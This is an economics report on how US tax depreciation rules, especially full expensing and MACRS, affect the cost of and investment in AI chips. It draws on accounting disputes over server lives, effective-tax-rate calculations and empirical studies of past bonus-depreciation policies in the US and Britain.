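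| Company | Book life of servers | Latest stated change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | Cut some from six to five in January 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in January 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None | |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None | |
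| CoreWeave (a neocloud) | Six years | Raised from five in January 2023 | $20 million less expense in 2023 |

Amazon said it shortened its estimate of how long servers last because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its own estimate on the same day, and CTech reports that Meta has since changed the estimate for some non-AI servers to seven years.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, called these longer lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the industry would understate its depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, assuming chips become obsolete in two or three years. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from the analyst Brightman, who counts hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of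 capital.

Nvidia replied in a memo to Wall Street analysts. According to Dubach, the company pointed to A100s from 2020 that customers still use heavily. Burry, who was betting against Nvidia's shares at the time, dismissed the memo as straw men, according to Deep News' *"Big Short" Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo, Confirms Holding Put Options* (2025). The argument was still going a year later, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told a conference in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

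Cooper doubts that the longer lives amount to misreporting. Under accounting rules, an asset's useful life depends on how long the particular company expects to use it, so two companies can reasonably assign different lives to the same chip. A company that overestimates must also take a visible charge later, as Amazon did with a charge of about $920 million for equipment it had decided to retire early.

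Rents are also evidence against a life of two or three years. It makes sense for an owner to keep running a chip as long as it earns more than its running costs, and a six-year-old A100 still earns about three times its running costs. Brightman's test includes the purchase price, which the owner can't recover by switching the chip off. But Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, is right that a working chip doesn't prove the accounting correct, because the chip may have lost most of its value years before anyone unplugs it. Zeoli's estimates suggest that the problem is timing. An H100 earns half of its six-year cash in the first two years, while equal yearly charges assign only a third of its cost to those years.

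The useful lives that companies assign to assets in their financial accounts do not set their tax deductions. Meta's change added $2.59 billion to its reported profit for 2025 but did not alter what it could deduct on its tax return. The dispute over useful lives is relevant here only as evidence about economic depreciation.

### The effective tax rate on an AI chip

The marginal effective tax rate is the share of the return on a just-worthwhile investment that tax takes over the asset's life. Starting from the user cost, one subtracts economic depreciation to get the return the chip must earn before tax, ρ. The rate is then

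(ρ − r)/ρ

where r is the return investors require after the company has paid its tax. Suppose shareholders put up all the money and require 7 percent. If $1 million of chips loses half its value each year, its user cost under MACRS is $586,700. Taking away the $500,000 loss in value leaves a return of $86,700. Investors need $70,000 of that and the other $16,700 goes in tax, for an effective rate of 19 percent. For slower losses the figures are:

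| Yearly loss in value | Value left after three years | User cost with full expensing | User cost under MACRS | Effective rate with full expensing | Effective rate under MACRS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 51% | $270,000 | $277,900 | 0% | 10% |
| 33% | 30% | $400,000 | $411,700 | 0% | 14% |
| 50% | 13% | $570,000 | $586,700 | 0% | 19% |

The rate rises down the table because MACRS puts chips in the same five-year class however quickly they lose value. The rate would reach the statutory 21 percent if the chips lost about 56 percent of their value a year. If 2 points of the 7 percent return are inflation, the three rates become roughly 13, 18 and 24 percent, and in the last case MACRS writes the chips off more slowly than they lose real value.

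The faster chips lose value, the stronger the case that full expensing is neutral rather than a subsidy. By the income-tax standard, full expensing is worth 5.4 cents per dollar on a chip that loses 20 percent of its value a year, but 2.6 cents on one that loses 50 percent. A critic who believes that AI chips are nearly worthless after three years should therefore think the subsidy is small.

Ending full expensing would raise the effective tax rate on the fastest-aging chips from zero to 19 percent, but it would raise their user cost, the total they must earn, by only 2.9 percent. Both percentages reflect the same $16,700 increase, which is a large part of the $86,700 return but a small part of the $586,700 user cost, most of which replaces the chips' lost value.

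People who think slow deductions punish investment will want to quote the effective rate, while those who think the write-off hardly changes what companies build will prefer the user cost. Critics worried about public budgets can point to lost revenue, which looks largest at the start. York estimates that permanent bonus depreciation costs $66.3 billion in its first year and $21.5 billion in its tenth, as companies use up the deductions on older equipment. The user cost is the better guide to the pace of investment, because a company deciding how many chips to buy has to cover their whole yearly cost.

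The Congressional Research Service's rates differ from those in the table mainly because they include the tax that shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains, which the simple calculation leaves out. The agency finds that the 2025 tax law cut the effective rate on equity-financed corporate equipment from 16.1 to 9.3 percent, not to zero. Shareholder taxes account for the 7.8 percent rate on assets that companies fully expense. These taxes are fairly low because, in the model, US shareholders who owe tax on their dividends hold only 24 percent of corporate stock. The average for equipment is slightly higher because it includes power lines owned by regulated utilities, which cannot use the write-off.

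The starting point also differs, because the 16.1 percent rate reflects the 40 percent bonus depreciation in force in early 2025 as well as MACRS. Without shareholder taxes, that rate would be about 9 percent. The simple formula gives 8.5 percent under the same bonus for a chip that loses 30 percent of its value a year, so the two methods agree closely when both include the bonus and exclude shareholder taxes. Adding shareholder taxes would raise the MACRS rates in the table to about 17, 21 and 26 percent.

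### Chips that a company scraps or sells early

These calculations assume that the company keeps its chips until the tax schedule ends. If it scraps them sooner, it can generally deduct whatever cost remains. Suppose it buys $1 million of chips and scraps them in the third year. Under MACRS, its scheduled deductions total $616,000, including half the usual amount for the third year. It deducts the remaining $384,000 as a loss. Because the company deducts the full cost within three years under MACRS, full expensing is worth 1.7 cents per dollar instead of 2.3, and lowers the user cost by 2.1 percent instead of 2.8. For chips that lose half their value each year, the effective tax rate under MACRS drops from 19 to 15 percent.

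The company gets this deduction only when it disposes of the chips. Amazon could record a charge in its accounts once it decided to retire servers early, but that decision alone did not entitle it to a tax loss. A company that moves old chips to less demanding work also has to stay on the original schedule.

If the company instead sells the chips in the third year for $300,000, it can deduct a loss of $84,000 under MACRS, because it had not yet deducted $384,000 of the cost. Under full expensing, the whole $300,000 is taxable. Net deductions total $700,000 either way. A buyer who qualifies for bonus depreciation on used equipment can deduct the $300,000 at once. If both companies pay tax at 21 percent, the buyer saves $63,000, the same amount the seller owes on the sale under full expensing.

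## What past write-offs did to the amount firms invested

Full expensing lowers the yearly cost of using AI chips by 2 or 3 percent, but how many more chips companies buy depends on how strongly they respond to cost. Economists have estimated this response from earlier tax changes, mostly by comparing companies that gained a lot with companies that gained little. Most find that faster write-offs raise investment, but they disagree widely about how much. The evidence is thinnest for very large companies buying short-lived equipment.

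### The first two rounds of bonus depreciation

Zwick and Mahon studied the tax returns of more than 120,000 US companies for 1993 to 2010. They compared industries within the same year, because Congress had introduced bonus depreciation during two downturns and a before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effect of the tax change with that of the recession. Companies that buy long-lived equipment, such as telephone lines or heavy machinery, gain more from a bonus than companies that buy mostly computers. If investment in the two groups would otherwise have moved together, the gap that opened when the bonus began measures its effect.

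Each industry's z, the present value of a dollar of deductions, is calculated from the mix of equipment its companies bought before 2001. On average, the bonus raised z by 4.8 cents in 2001–2004 and 7.8 cents in 2008–2010. Each extra cent raised the average company's spending on eligible equipment by about 3.7 percent.

That average counts a small machine shop as heavily as an airline. Weighting companies by how much they invest lowers the response to 2.9 percent for each extra cent. The sample covered only 44 percent of eligible US investment, so the paper extended the result to other businesses, using cautious assumptions where there was little evidence. Its resulting main estimates are that bonus depreciation raised eligible investment by 10.4 percent, or $73.6 billion a year, in the first round and by 16.9 percent, or $135 billion a year, in the second.

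| Estimated rise in eligible investment | 2001–2004 | 2008–2010 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average company in the sample | 19% | 33% |
| Sample, weighted by investment | 13.8% | 22.7% |
| All US businesses | 10.4% | 16.9% |
| All US businesses, lower bound | 3.9% | 6.0% |

The lower bound assumes the bonus had no effect on the industries that gained least, and counts only the extra investment by the others.

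Several checks support the finding. Investment in buildings, which mostly did not qualify for the write-offs, showed no clear change. The same comparison showed no effect or a negative one in four of five earlier recessions. The exception was the recession that began in 1973, when the government had just restored an investment tax credit and shortened depreciation schedules. Payrolls and borrowing rose along with equipment spending, which suggests that companies were buying more equipment and not just relabeling other costs. An unrelated boom in the industries with long-lived equipment could still have distorted the results, but two of the largest such industries, telecommunications and real estate, each did unusually badly in one of the two rounds of write-offs.

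### Which companies responded most

Small companies responded 95 percent more than large ones. For each extra cent of z, the smallest 30 percent of companies by sales raised their investment by 6.3 percent, and the largest 30 percent raised theirs by 3.2 percent. The top size group, which contained 5 percent of companies but did 62 percent of the investing, raised its investment by only 2.3 percent.

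Hyperscalers are far larger than the typical company in even that group. The average listed company at the time had sales of $1.8 billion, which put it in the top tenth of the sample, and a hyperscaler today sells at least a hundred times as much. The study has no separate estimate for companies that large, but the pattern in its results suggests they would respond less than the average company.

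Cash seems to be part of the reason the write-offs raised investment. Companies with little cash for their size responded more than twice as strongly as those with plenty. In Zwick and Mahon's example of a company buying $1 million of computers, bonus depreciation was worth $20,000 in present value but cut first-year tax by $140,000. A company that struggles to borrow may care more about the immediate tax saving.

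Companies also ignored tax savings that would arrive only later. Those with taxable income raised investment by 3.8 percent for each extra cent of z, while those without it showed no detectable response, even though they could carry the deductions forward to profitable years. Among profitable companies, those with large unused past losses responded about a third as strongly as those with small losses.

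The yearly limit on section 179, the separate write-off for small businesses, provided a second test of this. Many companies bought almost exactly as much equipment as the limit allowed. The number of companies within $250 of the limit was 5 to 15 times the number expected without it, and when Congress raised the limit, the cluster moved with it. Loss-making companies did not cluster there.

The researchers also found that companies with fast-growing sales, and companies that were likely to make large purchases anyway, responded less to the bonus. This result may describe the AI buildout better than the figures on company size do. One explanation is that a tax break has its greatest effect on a company that is undecided about investing this year, whereas a cloud company building data centers as fast as it can has already decided. The researchers treat this explanation as tentative because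 they could not observe companies' plans and because young companies did not fit the pattern.

### Computer buyers as the comparison group

This study used industries that buy mostly short-lived equipment as its comparison group. Without a bonus, z is 0.89 for computers, including AI chips. That is close to the top of the range across industries, which runs from about 0.87 at the tenth percentile to just under 0.90 at the ninetieth.

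This makes the result harder to apply to chips. A 50 percent bonus adds 5.5 cents to z for the computer buyer and 6.7 cents for an industry at the tenth percentile. The study measures the effect of that extra cent or so, but does not directly measure the effect of the first 5.5 cents, which nearly every company received. The figure of 3.7 percent applies to computer buyers only if each of those cents had the same effect as the extra one.

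Desai and Goolsbee (2004), in *Investment, Overhang, and Tax Policy*, doubted that bonus depreciation did much for short-lived equipment, because the present value of the tax saving is small. Zwick and Mahon reply that many companies do not judge the bonus by its present value, since they lack cash or focus on this year's tax bill. That reply is convincing for a small contractor but less so for a company that can pay for its servers out of profits, where Desai and Goolsbee's reasoning seems the better guide.

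Desai and Goolsbee's doubts are consistent with companies responding strongly to cost, because a strong response to a very small saving can still produce little investment. Using the accounts of listed companies from 1962 to 2003, they estimated that a fall of 0.01 in the tax term, the part of the user cost that depreciation rules can change, raised yearly investment by about 0.9 percent of a company's capital stock. Zwick and Mahon's figure for their broader sample is 1.6 percent. Desai and Goolsbee took their own estimate as evidence of how costly it is for a company to expand quickly. Chodorow-Reich argues that they misread it and that it comes closer to measuring how strongly companies respond to cost, in which case the response was strong.

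A comparison between industries also cannot show what happened to the economy as a whole. It removes anything that affected all companies in a given year, including any rise in equipment prices or wages that the bonus caused. If telecommunications companies expanded by hiring technicians away from software companies, the comparison would count the gap between them as extra investment, even though part of it was only a shift from one industry to the other. Kennedy and colleagues (2026), whose work Chodorow-Reich reviews, found a similar shift after the 2017 tax cut, when workers moved from businesses that pay no corporate tax to the corporations whose tax rate had fallen.

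### What a user-cost elasticity measures

Economists usually summarize these results as a user-cost elasticity, the percentage change in investment or capital for a 1 percent change in the user cost. Published estimates range from about 0.3 to more than 7, ignoring the minus sign. Chodorow-Reich shows that much of this spread comes from using the same term for different quantities.

Suppose the yearly cost of equipment falls by 1 percent for a parcel company. Some studies hold output fixed, so they measure only how far the company replaces workers with machines while delivering the same number of parcels. Their estimates range from about 0.3 to 1.

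In reality the company would also grow. Cheaper equipment lets it deliver more parcels, which requires more equipment, which again raises output. In the simplest version of the model, equipment increases by 1 percent in the first round, then by a further γ percent, then γ² percent, and so on, where γ is the percentage rise in revenue when the company adds 1 percent more equipment and hires the workers to go with it. The sum is

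1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With Chodorow-Reich's example value of γ = 5/7, the long-run elasticity is 3.5. Hall and Jorgenson's 1967 calculations stopped after the first round, which gave an elasticity of 1, and official forecasts still use that figure. The economist Robert Coen pointed out the omission in 1969.

If equipment becomes cheaper for every company, they cannot all hire more workers, so wages rise and each round of growth is smaller. With the total number of workers fixed, Chodorow-Reich estimates that a 1 percent fall in the user cost of capital raises the economy's capital stock by 0.65 to 1.7 percent in the long run. The lower figures apply if machines are poor substitutes for workers.

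The measured elasticity also depends on the period studied. A company with $100 million of equipment that wears out at 10 percent a year spends $10 million a year on replacements. If a 1 percent fall in the cost of equipment makes it want 1 percent more, it must buy an extra $1 million. Spreading that purchase over two years raises annual spending by 5 percent, after which spending settles about 1 percent above the old level. The measured elasticity would therefore be 5 over the first two years but 1 over the long run.

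Chodorow-Reich converts the short-run studies' results to a common measure, the change in a company's yearly investment as a share of its capital. Most estimates imply that a 1 percent fall in the user cost raises this share by 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points. A company that normally invests 10 percent of its capital each year would therefore invest 2.5 to 7.5 percent more.

The Congressional Research Service uses a range of 0.3 to 0.9, with a midpoint of 0.6, in its estimates for the 2025 tax law, and describes Chodorow-Reich's range as similar. But the two ranges are in different units. The agency's figures are percentage changes in investment, while Chodorow-Reich's are changes in investment as a share of capital and become five to ten times larger when converted to percentage changes in investment. The agency's range also comes from studies that hold output fixed, so it leaves out the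 effect of a company's growth on its investment.

### Estimates from the 2017 tax law

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 changed the user cost by more than the earlier bonuses had, because it both cut the corporate rate and raised the bonus. In *Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy*, Chodorow-Reich, Smith, Zidar and Zwick (2025) used corporate tax returns from 2015 to 2019 to compare companies that the law affected differently. Among companies with no foreign operations, a 1 percent fall in the tax term raised investment by about 4.3 percent. Kennedy and colleagues compared ordinary corporations with businesses whose profits are taxed only as their owners' income. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues converted the two results to a common basis and found that the responses were almost the same size.

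The same conversion gives about 4.4 percent for the top size group in Zwick and Mahon. Because the estimates from separate tax changes are so similar, a short-run response of about that size is credible for fairly large companies. It is less certain for hyperscalers, which operate in many countries. The study of the 2017 law also models how a company's investment abroad affects its investment at home, but the 4.3 percent figure excludes companies that invest abroad.

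Hartley, Hassett and Rauh (2025), in *Firm Investment and the User Cost of Capital*, compared types of asset instead of companies. For 93 categories, from farm tractors to mainframes, they calculated how far the 2017 law lowered the user cost and then checked whether investment rose more where the cost fell more. On average, a fall of 1 percentage point in the user cost went with a rise of 1.86 points in yearly investment as a share of capital. The average user cost before the law was 20.6 percent of an asset's price and the average investment share was 18.2 percent, so the elasticity is

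1.86 × 20.6/18.2 = 2.11

This is about three times the 0.7 that the Congressional Budget Office uses in its forecasts.

The result is less stable than a single figure suggests, because it varies by year and depends on how outliers are treated. In the working draft, the yearly estimates range from 1.06 in 2019 to 3.05 in 2022, and only three of the six are statistically significant, one of them weakly. The outliers can be extreme. One small category, research by makers of computer and electronic products, recorded investment of 244 percent of its capital in 2016 and 29 percent in 2017. The draft limits the influence of the most extreme 5 percent of values at each end, which is reasonable and gives an estimate of 1.69 for 2018. With no limit, that estimate would be about 13, and with a 10 percent limit it would be 1.25.

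Hartley and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of faster write-offs from that of the lower tax rate. In 2021 and 2022, investment rose most in the assets that gained most from faster write-offs, while the rate cut showed no clear effect. This is some of the most direct evidence that faster write-offs themselves affected investment, but in those years the economy was also recovering from the pandemic and demand for different kinds of equipment was shifting sharply.

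The Congressional Research Service objects that the study gets the user cost of power structures wrong. Hartley and colleagues have it falling by 10 percent, but the agency calculates that it rose by 1 percent, because the 2017 law took bonus depreciation away from regulated utilities. Investment in power structures grew after the law passed, so the error would wrongly attribute that growth to a tax cut. The objection is sound, but the study appears to give all 93 categories equal weight, so an error in one of them probably explains only a small part of the result.

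Chodorow-Reich's more basic criticism is that Hartley and colleagues call their response larger than earlier ones, even though several of the estimates they compare it with hold output fixed. Measured the same way, their results fall within the usual range of 0.25 to 0.75. Even that comparison is uncertain, because companies can switch between types of equipment. If a tax change leads a company to buy more machinery and fewer vehicles, a study that compares asset types will show a response even if the company's total investment stays the same.

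The two main studies rank computers in opposite ways by how much they gained from tax changes. Hartley and colleagues measure the gain in percentage points of user cost, which puts computers among the assets that gained most. Computers have a very high user cost, about 52 percent of their price a year, and the 2017 law lowered it by 1.7 points, about twice the average for all assets. In percentage terms, their user cost fell by only 3.3 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for the average asset. Zwick and Mahon, who looked at the value of the deductions, placed computer buyers among those that gained least. Neither study reports separately how investment in computing hardware responded.

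### How far apart the estimates are

The Congressional Research Service calculates that the 2025 tax law lowered the average user cost of business assets by 2.2 percent. Applying each estimate to this figure shows how much depends on the choice of elasticity:

| Estimate | What rises when the user cost falls by 1 percent | Effect of a 2.2 percent fall |
|---|---|---:|
| Congressional Research Service | Business investment in the long run, by 0.3 to 0.9 percent | 0.7% to 2.0% |
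| Chodorow-Reich, whole economy | The economy's capital stock in the long run, by 0.65 to 1.7 percent | 1.4% to 3.7% |
| Hartley and colleagues | Investment in one type of asset relative to others, by 2.11 percent | 4.6% |
| Zwick and Mahon, largest companies | A company's investment in the short run relative to others, by about 4.4 percent | 9.7% |
| Chodorow-Reich, range across studies | A company's investment in the short run, by 2.5 to 7.5 percent if it replaces a tenth of its capital each year | 5.5% to 16.5% |

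The bottom rows show how much more a company would invest than a similar company that got no tax cut. They are not forecasts for the economy, because higher wages and interest rates would hold companies back if they all tried to expand by that much at once. Equipment prices might rise too, as the economist Austan Goolsbee found for earlier tax credits, although later research disputes this. The top row is probably too low because it leaves out growth in output. For the long run, the economy-wide range of 0.65 to 1.7 is the best supported, and its lower end is close to the agency's midpoint. The effect on investment could be larger in the first few years, as companies build up to the higher level of capital.

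Economists have not settled the question even for the 2017 law. In a late 2023 poll that Chodorow-Reich cites, 30 percent of the economists surveyed agreed that the law had made the corporate capital stock substantially larger, 33 percent disagreed and 36 percent were uncertain.

### Britain's write-off for small firms' computers

British governments have often given small and medium-sized companies faster write-offs than large ones, which lets researchers compare companies on either side of a size limit. Maffini, Xing and Devereux (2019), in *The Impact of Investment Incentives*, used a 2004 increase in these limits. Companies that newly qualified for a larger first-year deduction raised their yearly investment, as a share of capital, by a little over 2 percentage points compared with companies that still did not qualify. This agrees with the US finding that faster deductions lead to more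 investment, even though Britain has different tax schedules and the study grouped companies by a legal size limit instead of by industry.

The closest historical test on computing hardware comes from a British rule that, from 2000 to 2004, let small companies deduct the full cost of information and communication technology in the first year. Gaggl and Wright (2017), in *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, used the rule to study how buying more of this technology affects a company. They found that the new equipment mainly complemented non-routine mental work, such as analysis and management, and led to organizational changes that widened pay gaps within companies.

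The study examined jobs and wages, but its method works only if the write-off changed how much technology companies bought. If eligible companies had bought the same computers as other companies, the study would have had no extra equipment whose effects it could measure. It is therefore evidence against the view that computers lose value too quickly for a write-off to matter at all.

Its results are a much weaker guide to the size of the effect on a hyperscaler. In Zwick and Mahon's data, the smallest companies responded nearly three times as strongly as the top size group, so an estimate from small companies would need to shrink by almost two thirds, before any adjustment for the hyperscalers' even greater size. The tax saving may also have determined whether a small company bought its first proper computer network, which it could buy off the shelf without affecting the market price. A cloud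 company ordering tens of thousands of AI chips already knows it needs them, and its order is large enough to make other buyers wait longer.

### Adjusting the estimates for AI hardware

The older US estimates predate the 2017 cut in the corporate tax rate, which roughly halved the effect of an extra cent of z on the user cost. If companies still respond to cost as they did then, Zwick and Mahon's estimate of 3.7 percent more investment for each extra cent falls to about 1.9 percent, and their estimate for the top size group falls from 2.3 to about 1.1 percent. Applying their published estimates directly to the 2025 tax law would therefore overstate its effect on investment by a factor of about two.

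The short-run response is also smaller because chips lose value quickly. With middle values in Chodorow-Reich's model, a 1 percent fall in the user cost initially raises a company's investment by 5 percent if its equipment loses 10 percent of its value a year. With the other assumptions unchanged, the increase is about 2.4 percent if the equipment is AI chips that lose 30 percent a year. The company must spend 30 percent of the value of its chips on replacements each year, so a given addition to its stock raises its purchases by a smaller percentage. The response would be smaller still for a company whose stock of chips is growing quickly, because its purchases are even larger relative to what it owns.

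The model also assumes that a company can buy as much equipment as it wants at the going price and has a settled estimate of how much extra revenue the equipment will bring. There is no direct evidence on whether these assumptions hold for AI companies, but both are doubtful for AI chips. Congress also passed the two rounds of bonus depreciation that Zwick and Mahon studied as temporary measures, so companies had a reason to hurry that they don't have under the permanent 2025 rule.

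## How temporary write-offs shift the date of purchases

A permanent write-off lowers the yearly cost of using equipment, so companies want to own more of it. A temporary write-off also makes equipment cheaper this year than next. A company that had planned to buy next year can save money by buying now, even if it owns no more equipment in the long run.

The user cost formula can include this effect if the after-tax price, p(1 − tz), differs between this year (q₀) and next year (q₁). A company that buys a chip now needs to buy 1 − d fewer chips next year, so the cost of using the chip for one year is

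c = [q₀(1 + r) − (1 − d)q₁]/(1 − t)

When q₀ and q₁ are equal, this is the same formula as before. When full expensing is about to end, q₁ is higher than q₀ and this year's user cost falls. The next table compares chips that lose 30 percent of their value a year with cable lines, which are 15-year property and lose about 2.4 percent. It uses a 21 percent tax rate and a 7 percent required return.

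| Yearly user cost of $1 million of equipment | Chips | Cable lines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full expensing that companies expect to last | $370,000 | $94,000 |
| Last year before full expensing ends | $349,500 | $5,500 |
| MACRS alone, after it ends | $380,800 | $102,500 |

In the last year of full expensing, the user cost of the cable line is almost zero, because the line will keep nearly all its value while the after-tax price of a new one rises by 9 percent. The user cost of the chips falls by 5.5 percent.

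### What House and Shapiro found

*Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* (House and Shapiro, 2008) is the classic study of this effect. The value of a very long-lived asset depends on decades of future service, so a tax break lasting a year or two hardly changes it. House and Shapiro argue that companies will therefore keep moving purchases into the tax-break period until a higher price, or the disruption of installing so much at once, cancels out the tax saving. How much they buy in that period then depends mostly on how easily suppliers and installers can take on more work.

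The paper calculates the effect of a subsidy worth 1 percent of the purchase price for assets that wear out at different speeds. The figures below assume that a 1 percent rise in price brings forth 10 percent more supply:

| Length of the subsidy | Rise in purchases, asset losing 2% a year | Rise in purchases, asset losing 25% a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six months | 9.8% | 8.1% |
| One year | 9.5% | 6.7% |
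| Three years | 8.7% | 4.4% |
| Permanent | 4.5% | 3.7% |

For the long-lived asset, even a three-year subsidy has almost twice the effect of a permanent one. The difference is small for an asset that ages about as fast as a chip, because if a company buys such an asset three years early, it will have lost most of its value by the date the company originally planned to buy it.

Bonus depreciation is also a smaller subsidy for computers than for longer-lived property. At a 5 percent interest rate and the tax rates of the time, House and Shapiro put the value of a 50 percent bonus at about 1.3 percent of the cost of five-year property, such as computers, and 3.9 percent for 15-year property, such as cable lines. Together with the three-year row of the table, these values imply that purchases would rise by about 5.5 percent for computers and 34 percent for cable lines.

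"Temporary Investment Tax Incentives," a 2008 paper by Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro, tests the theory with quarterly data on 36 types of equipment and buildings. It compares actual purchases from 2001 to 2006 with forecasts of what companies would have bought without the bonus. Investment rose sharply in eligible property with 15- and 20-year schedules, such as radio towers and power lines, and much less in short-lived equipment. Buildings on the 39-year schedule, which did not qualify, showed no similar rise. The results imply that supply rose 6 to 14 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price or installation cost of equipment.

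The evidence on dates is less clear. The pattern appeared in late 2001, months before the president signed the law in March 2002. This fits the theory because the House of Representatives had passed a bill that October with a retroactive start date. But purchases did not clearly return to normal when the bonus expired at the end of 2004. House and Shapiro suggest that long construction times and a separate write-off for small businesses, which Congress had extended, made the end date less definite. Many companies may also have doubted that the bonus would end, since 62 percent of business economists surveyed in January 2004 expected an extension. The study is therefore stronger evidence that companies bought more of the favored equipment than that they moved purchases from 2005 into 2004.

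Cohen and Cummins (2006) found the bonus ineffective. House and Shapiro reply that this earlier study mostly compared five-year with seven-year equipment, and neither gained much from the bonus. That is a fair defense of their own result, but it also suggests that a temporary bonus would have little effect on purchases of computers, which are five-year equipment.

### Buying chips in December or January

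Suppose Congress sets full expensing to end on December 31, and equipment placed in service later gets only MACRS deductions. A company is deciding whether to put $1 million of chips into service in December or January. If each year's tax falls due on a single date, the December purchase saves $210,000 on this year's bill. The January purchase saves tax worth about $174,600 today, because its deductions are slower and start a tax year later. Buying in December is therefore worth about $35,400 more. The expiry accounts for roughly $21,600 of this. The company would gain the rest in any year, because December purchases always bring deductions a tax year sooner.

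However, the company has to own the chips for an extra month, which costs about $24,400 after tax, consisting of a $4,600 return on the $790,000 of its own money and $19,800 of lost value. A month of break-even revenue would just cover this cost. If the chips are ready but have no customers until January, the company bears the full cost. The loss is larger if a new generation of chips arrives in January, because the company could have bought more computing for the same money by waiting.

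| Gain or loss from buying in December instead of January | Full expensing ends December 31 | Full expensing is permanent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chips earn break-even revenue from December | +$35,400 | +$13,700 |
| Chips are ready but idle until January | +$11,000 | −$10,600 |
| Chips earn revenue from December, but a new model in January offers 10% more computing per dollar | −$16,700 | −$38,300 |

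The write-off's expiry changes the decision only when the chips would sit idle. In the last case, a new model offering only about 7.5 percent more computing per dollar would make waiting the better choice. A company with customers already queuing for chips would buy as early as it could under either rule.

The tax saving would cover the cost of leaving the chips idle for about six weeks. Buying $1 million of cable lines before the deadline saves about $80,700 in tax, and each idle month costs only $6,200, so the company could install them about a year before it needed them.

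### The phase-down and the retroactive 2025 start

Each 20-percentage-point cut in bonus depreciation from 2023 onward raised the after-tax cost of $1 million of chips by about $4,300. Leaving those chips idle for five days would cost about as much, so the phase-down gave cloud companies little reason to buy early.

Expecting Congress to restore full expensing could have encouraged companies to delay purchases instead, but this incentive was also weak for chips. A company certain in late 2024 that 2025 purchases would get full expensing would still have done about $4,500 better per $1 million of chips by buying in December with the 60 percent bonus, because the deductions came a tax year sooner. A buyer of cable lines would have gained $14,900 per $1 million by waiting.

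Some manufacturers reported delays. In *Small Manufacturers*, published by NAM, a trade group lobbying for full expensing, the president of a North Carolina company described putting off an equipment purchase after the bonus fell to 60 percent. Industrial Info Resources reported a survey in which nearly 7 in 10 respondents said they would wait to buy equipment if Congress did not quickly extend the 2017 law. These are statements of intent from businesses with an interest in the outcome, and the survey question covered the whole law. Companies also had other reasons to wait. Fortune (2024) described a survey in which the share of companies taking more than one precaution before the presidential election rose from 6 to 11 percent within one quarter.

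Congress often backdates a tax break so that companies don't postpone purchases while it debates. If the 2025 tax law had covered only purchases made after it was signed on July 4, a company about to buy $1 million of chips in June could have saved $13,900 by waiting a few weeks.

In Fox Business' *Trump's 'big, beautiful bill' sparks investment surge across American businesses*, Joe Lavorgna, counselor to the Treasury secretary, said that the tax break's January start date had "encouraged companies to actually start the capex boom". The department pointed to a 16.6 percent rise in capital spending in the first half of 2025. A critic quoted by Common Dreams called the backdating a windfall, because a tax break cannot change what a company has already bought. According to The Conference Board's *Retroactive 100% Bonus Depreciation Deductions for Businesses*, supporters answer that signals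 from the president and congressional Republicans had encouraged companies to buy before the law passed.

House and Shapiro's finding for late 2001 makes some anticipation plausible, but the Treasury's figure cannot show how much, because it covers all capital spending at a time when AI demand and new tariffs were also affecting purchases. A better test would be whether spending rose most on the equipment that gained most from the law.

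The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that backdating the rule would reduce tax revenue by $16.0 billion in fiscal 2025 and $10.5 billion in 2026, but by only $3.0 billion over ten years, because companies would have fewer deductions left to take in later years. At a 7 percent discount rate, the delay in paying tax is worth about $7 billion to them.

Since the law passed, companies have had no deadline to beat. Within weeks, the House Ways and Means Committee's *Big, Beautiful Success Story* (2025) claimed that businesses were planning new equipment orders because of it. That November, Bloomberg Tax's *Companies Reap Tax Boon as Law's Boost for Investment Kicks In* (2025) listed Meta and Boeing among companies whose capital spending had grown faster since July, but that alone does not show that the law was the cause. In *Did the OBBB Affect Firms' Plans for 2026?*, a survey for the Federal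 Reserve Bank of Atlanta by Foster, McClure and colleagues (2026), only 17 percent of companies said the law had raised their planned investment for 2026, while 78 percent had not considered it or expected no real change. These figures are shares of companies, so they reveal little about a few hyperscalers with enormous budgets.

### Britain's temporary write-offs

Britain offered two temporary write-offs in a row, a "super-deduction" and then full expensing. The super-deduction let companies deduct more than the full cost of equipment. Official forecasters first expected earlier purchases to raise investment by 10 percent at the peak of the effect, then cut this to 5 percent, according to a parliamentary answer on the website Parallel Parliament. As the super-deduction ended in early 2023, the national statistics office suggested that companies had made some investments earlier to qualify,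 the Tax Foundation reports. Investment kept rising the next quarter, but full expensing had replaced the super-deduction, so companies had little reason to cut back.

The British government first announced full expensing for only three years. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *The impact of corporation tax changes on business investment* records a forecast that this temporary version would raise investment by just over 3 percent a year. Companies surveyed by the Bank of England expected an average rise of 1.5 percent. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Full expensing and the corporation tax base* (2023) argued that the temporary policy would mainly change the timing of investment, and noted that official forecasters expected no long-run effect on Britain's capital stock. The figures suggest that companies move purchases to meet a deadline, but by less than forecasters expected.

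### Announcing an end to full expensing

If Congress announced that full expensing would end in a year, companies would buy more chips before the deadline and fewer after it. As the first table shows, the chips' user cost would drop by 5.5 percent in the final year and then rise to 2.9 percent above its original level. So if the government ended expensing this way to slow the growth of computing power, growth would speed up at first.

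A company that spends $1 billion a month on chips and brings forward the purchases it had planned for the first six weeks after the deadline would buy $1.5 billion more before the deadline and $1.5 billion less just after it. By comparison, Chodorow-Reich's economy-wide estimates imply a lasting reduction of only about $20 million to $50 million a month. For long-lived assets, House and Shapiro expect no visible slump after a deadline, because companies spread the reduction over many years. With chips the slump would come quickly, because the extra chips would lose two thirds of their value within three years.

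Congress can prevent most of the rush by applying the change from the day a bill is introduced, as it often does with tax changes. The deadline has then passed by the time companies read the bill. Companies could still hurry their purchases if they expected the bill, or keep buying as before if they thought it might fail.

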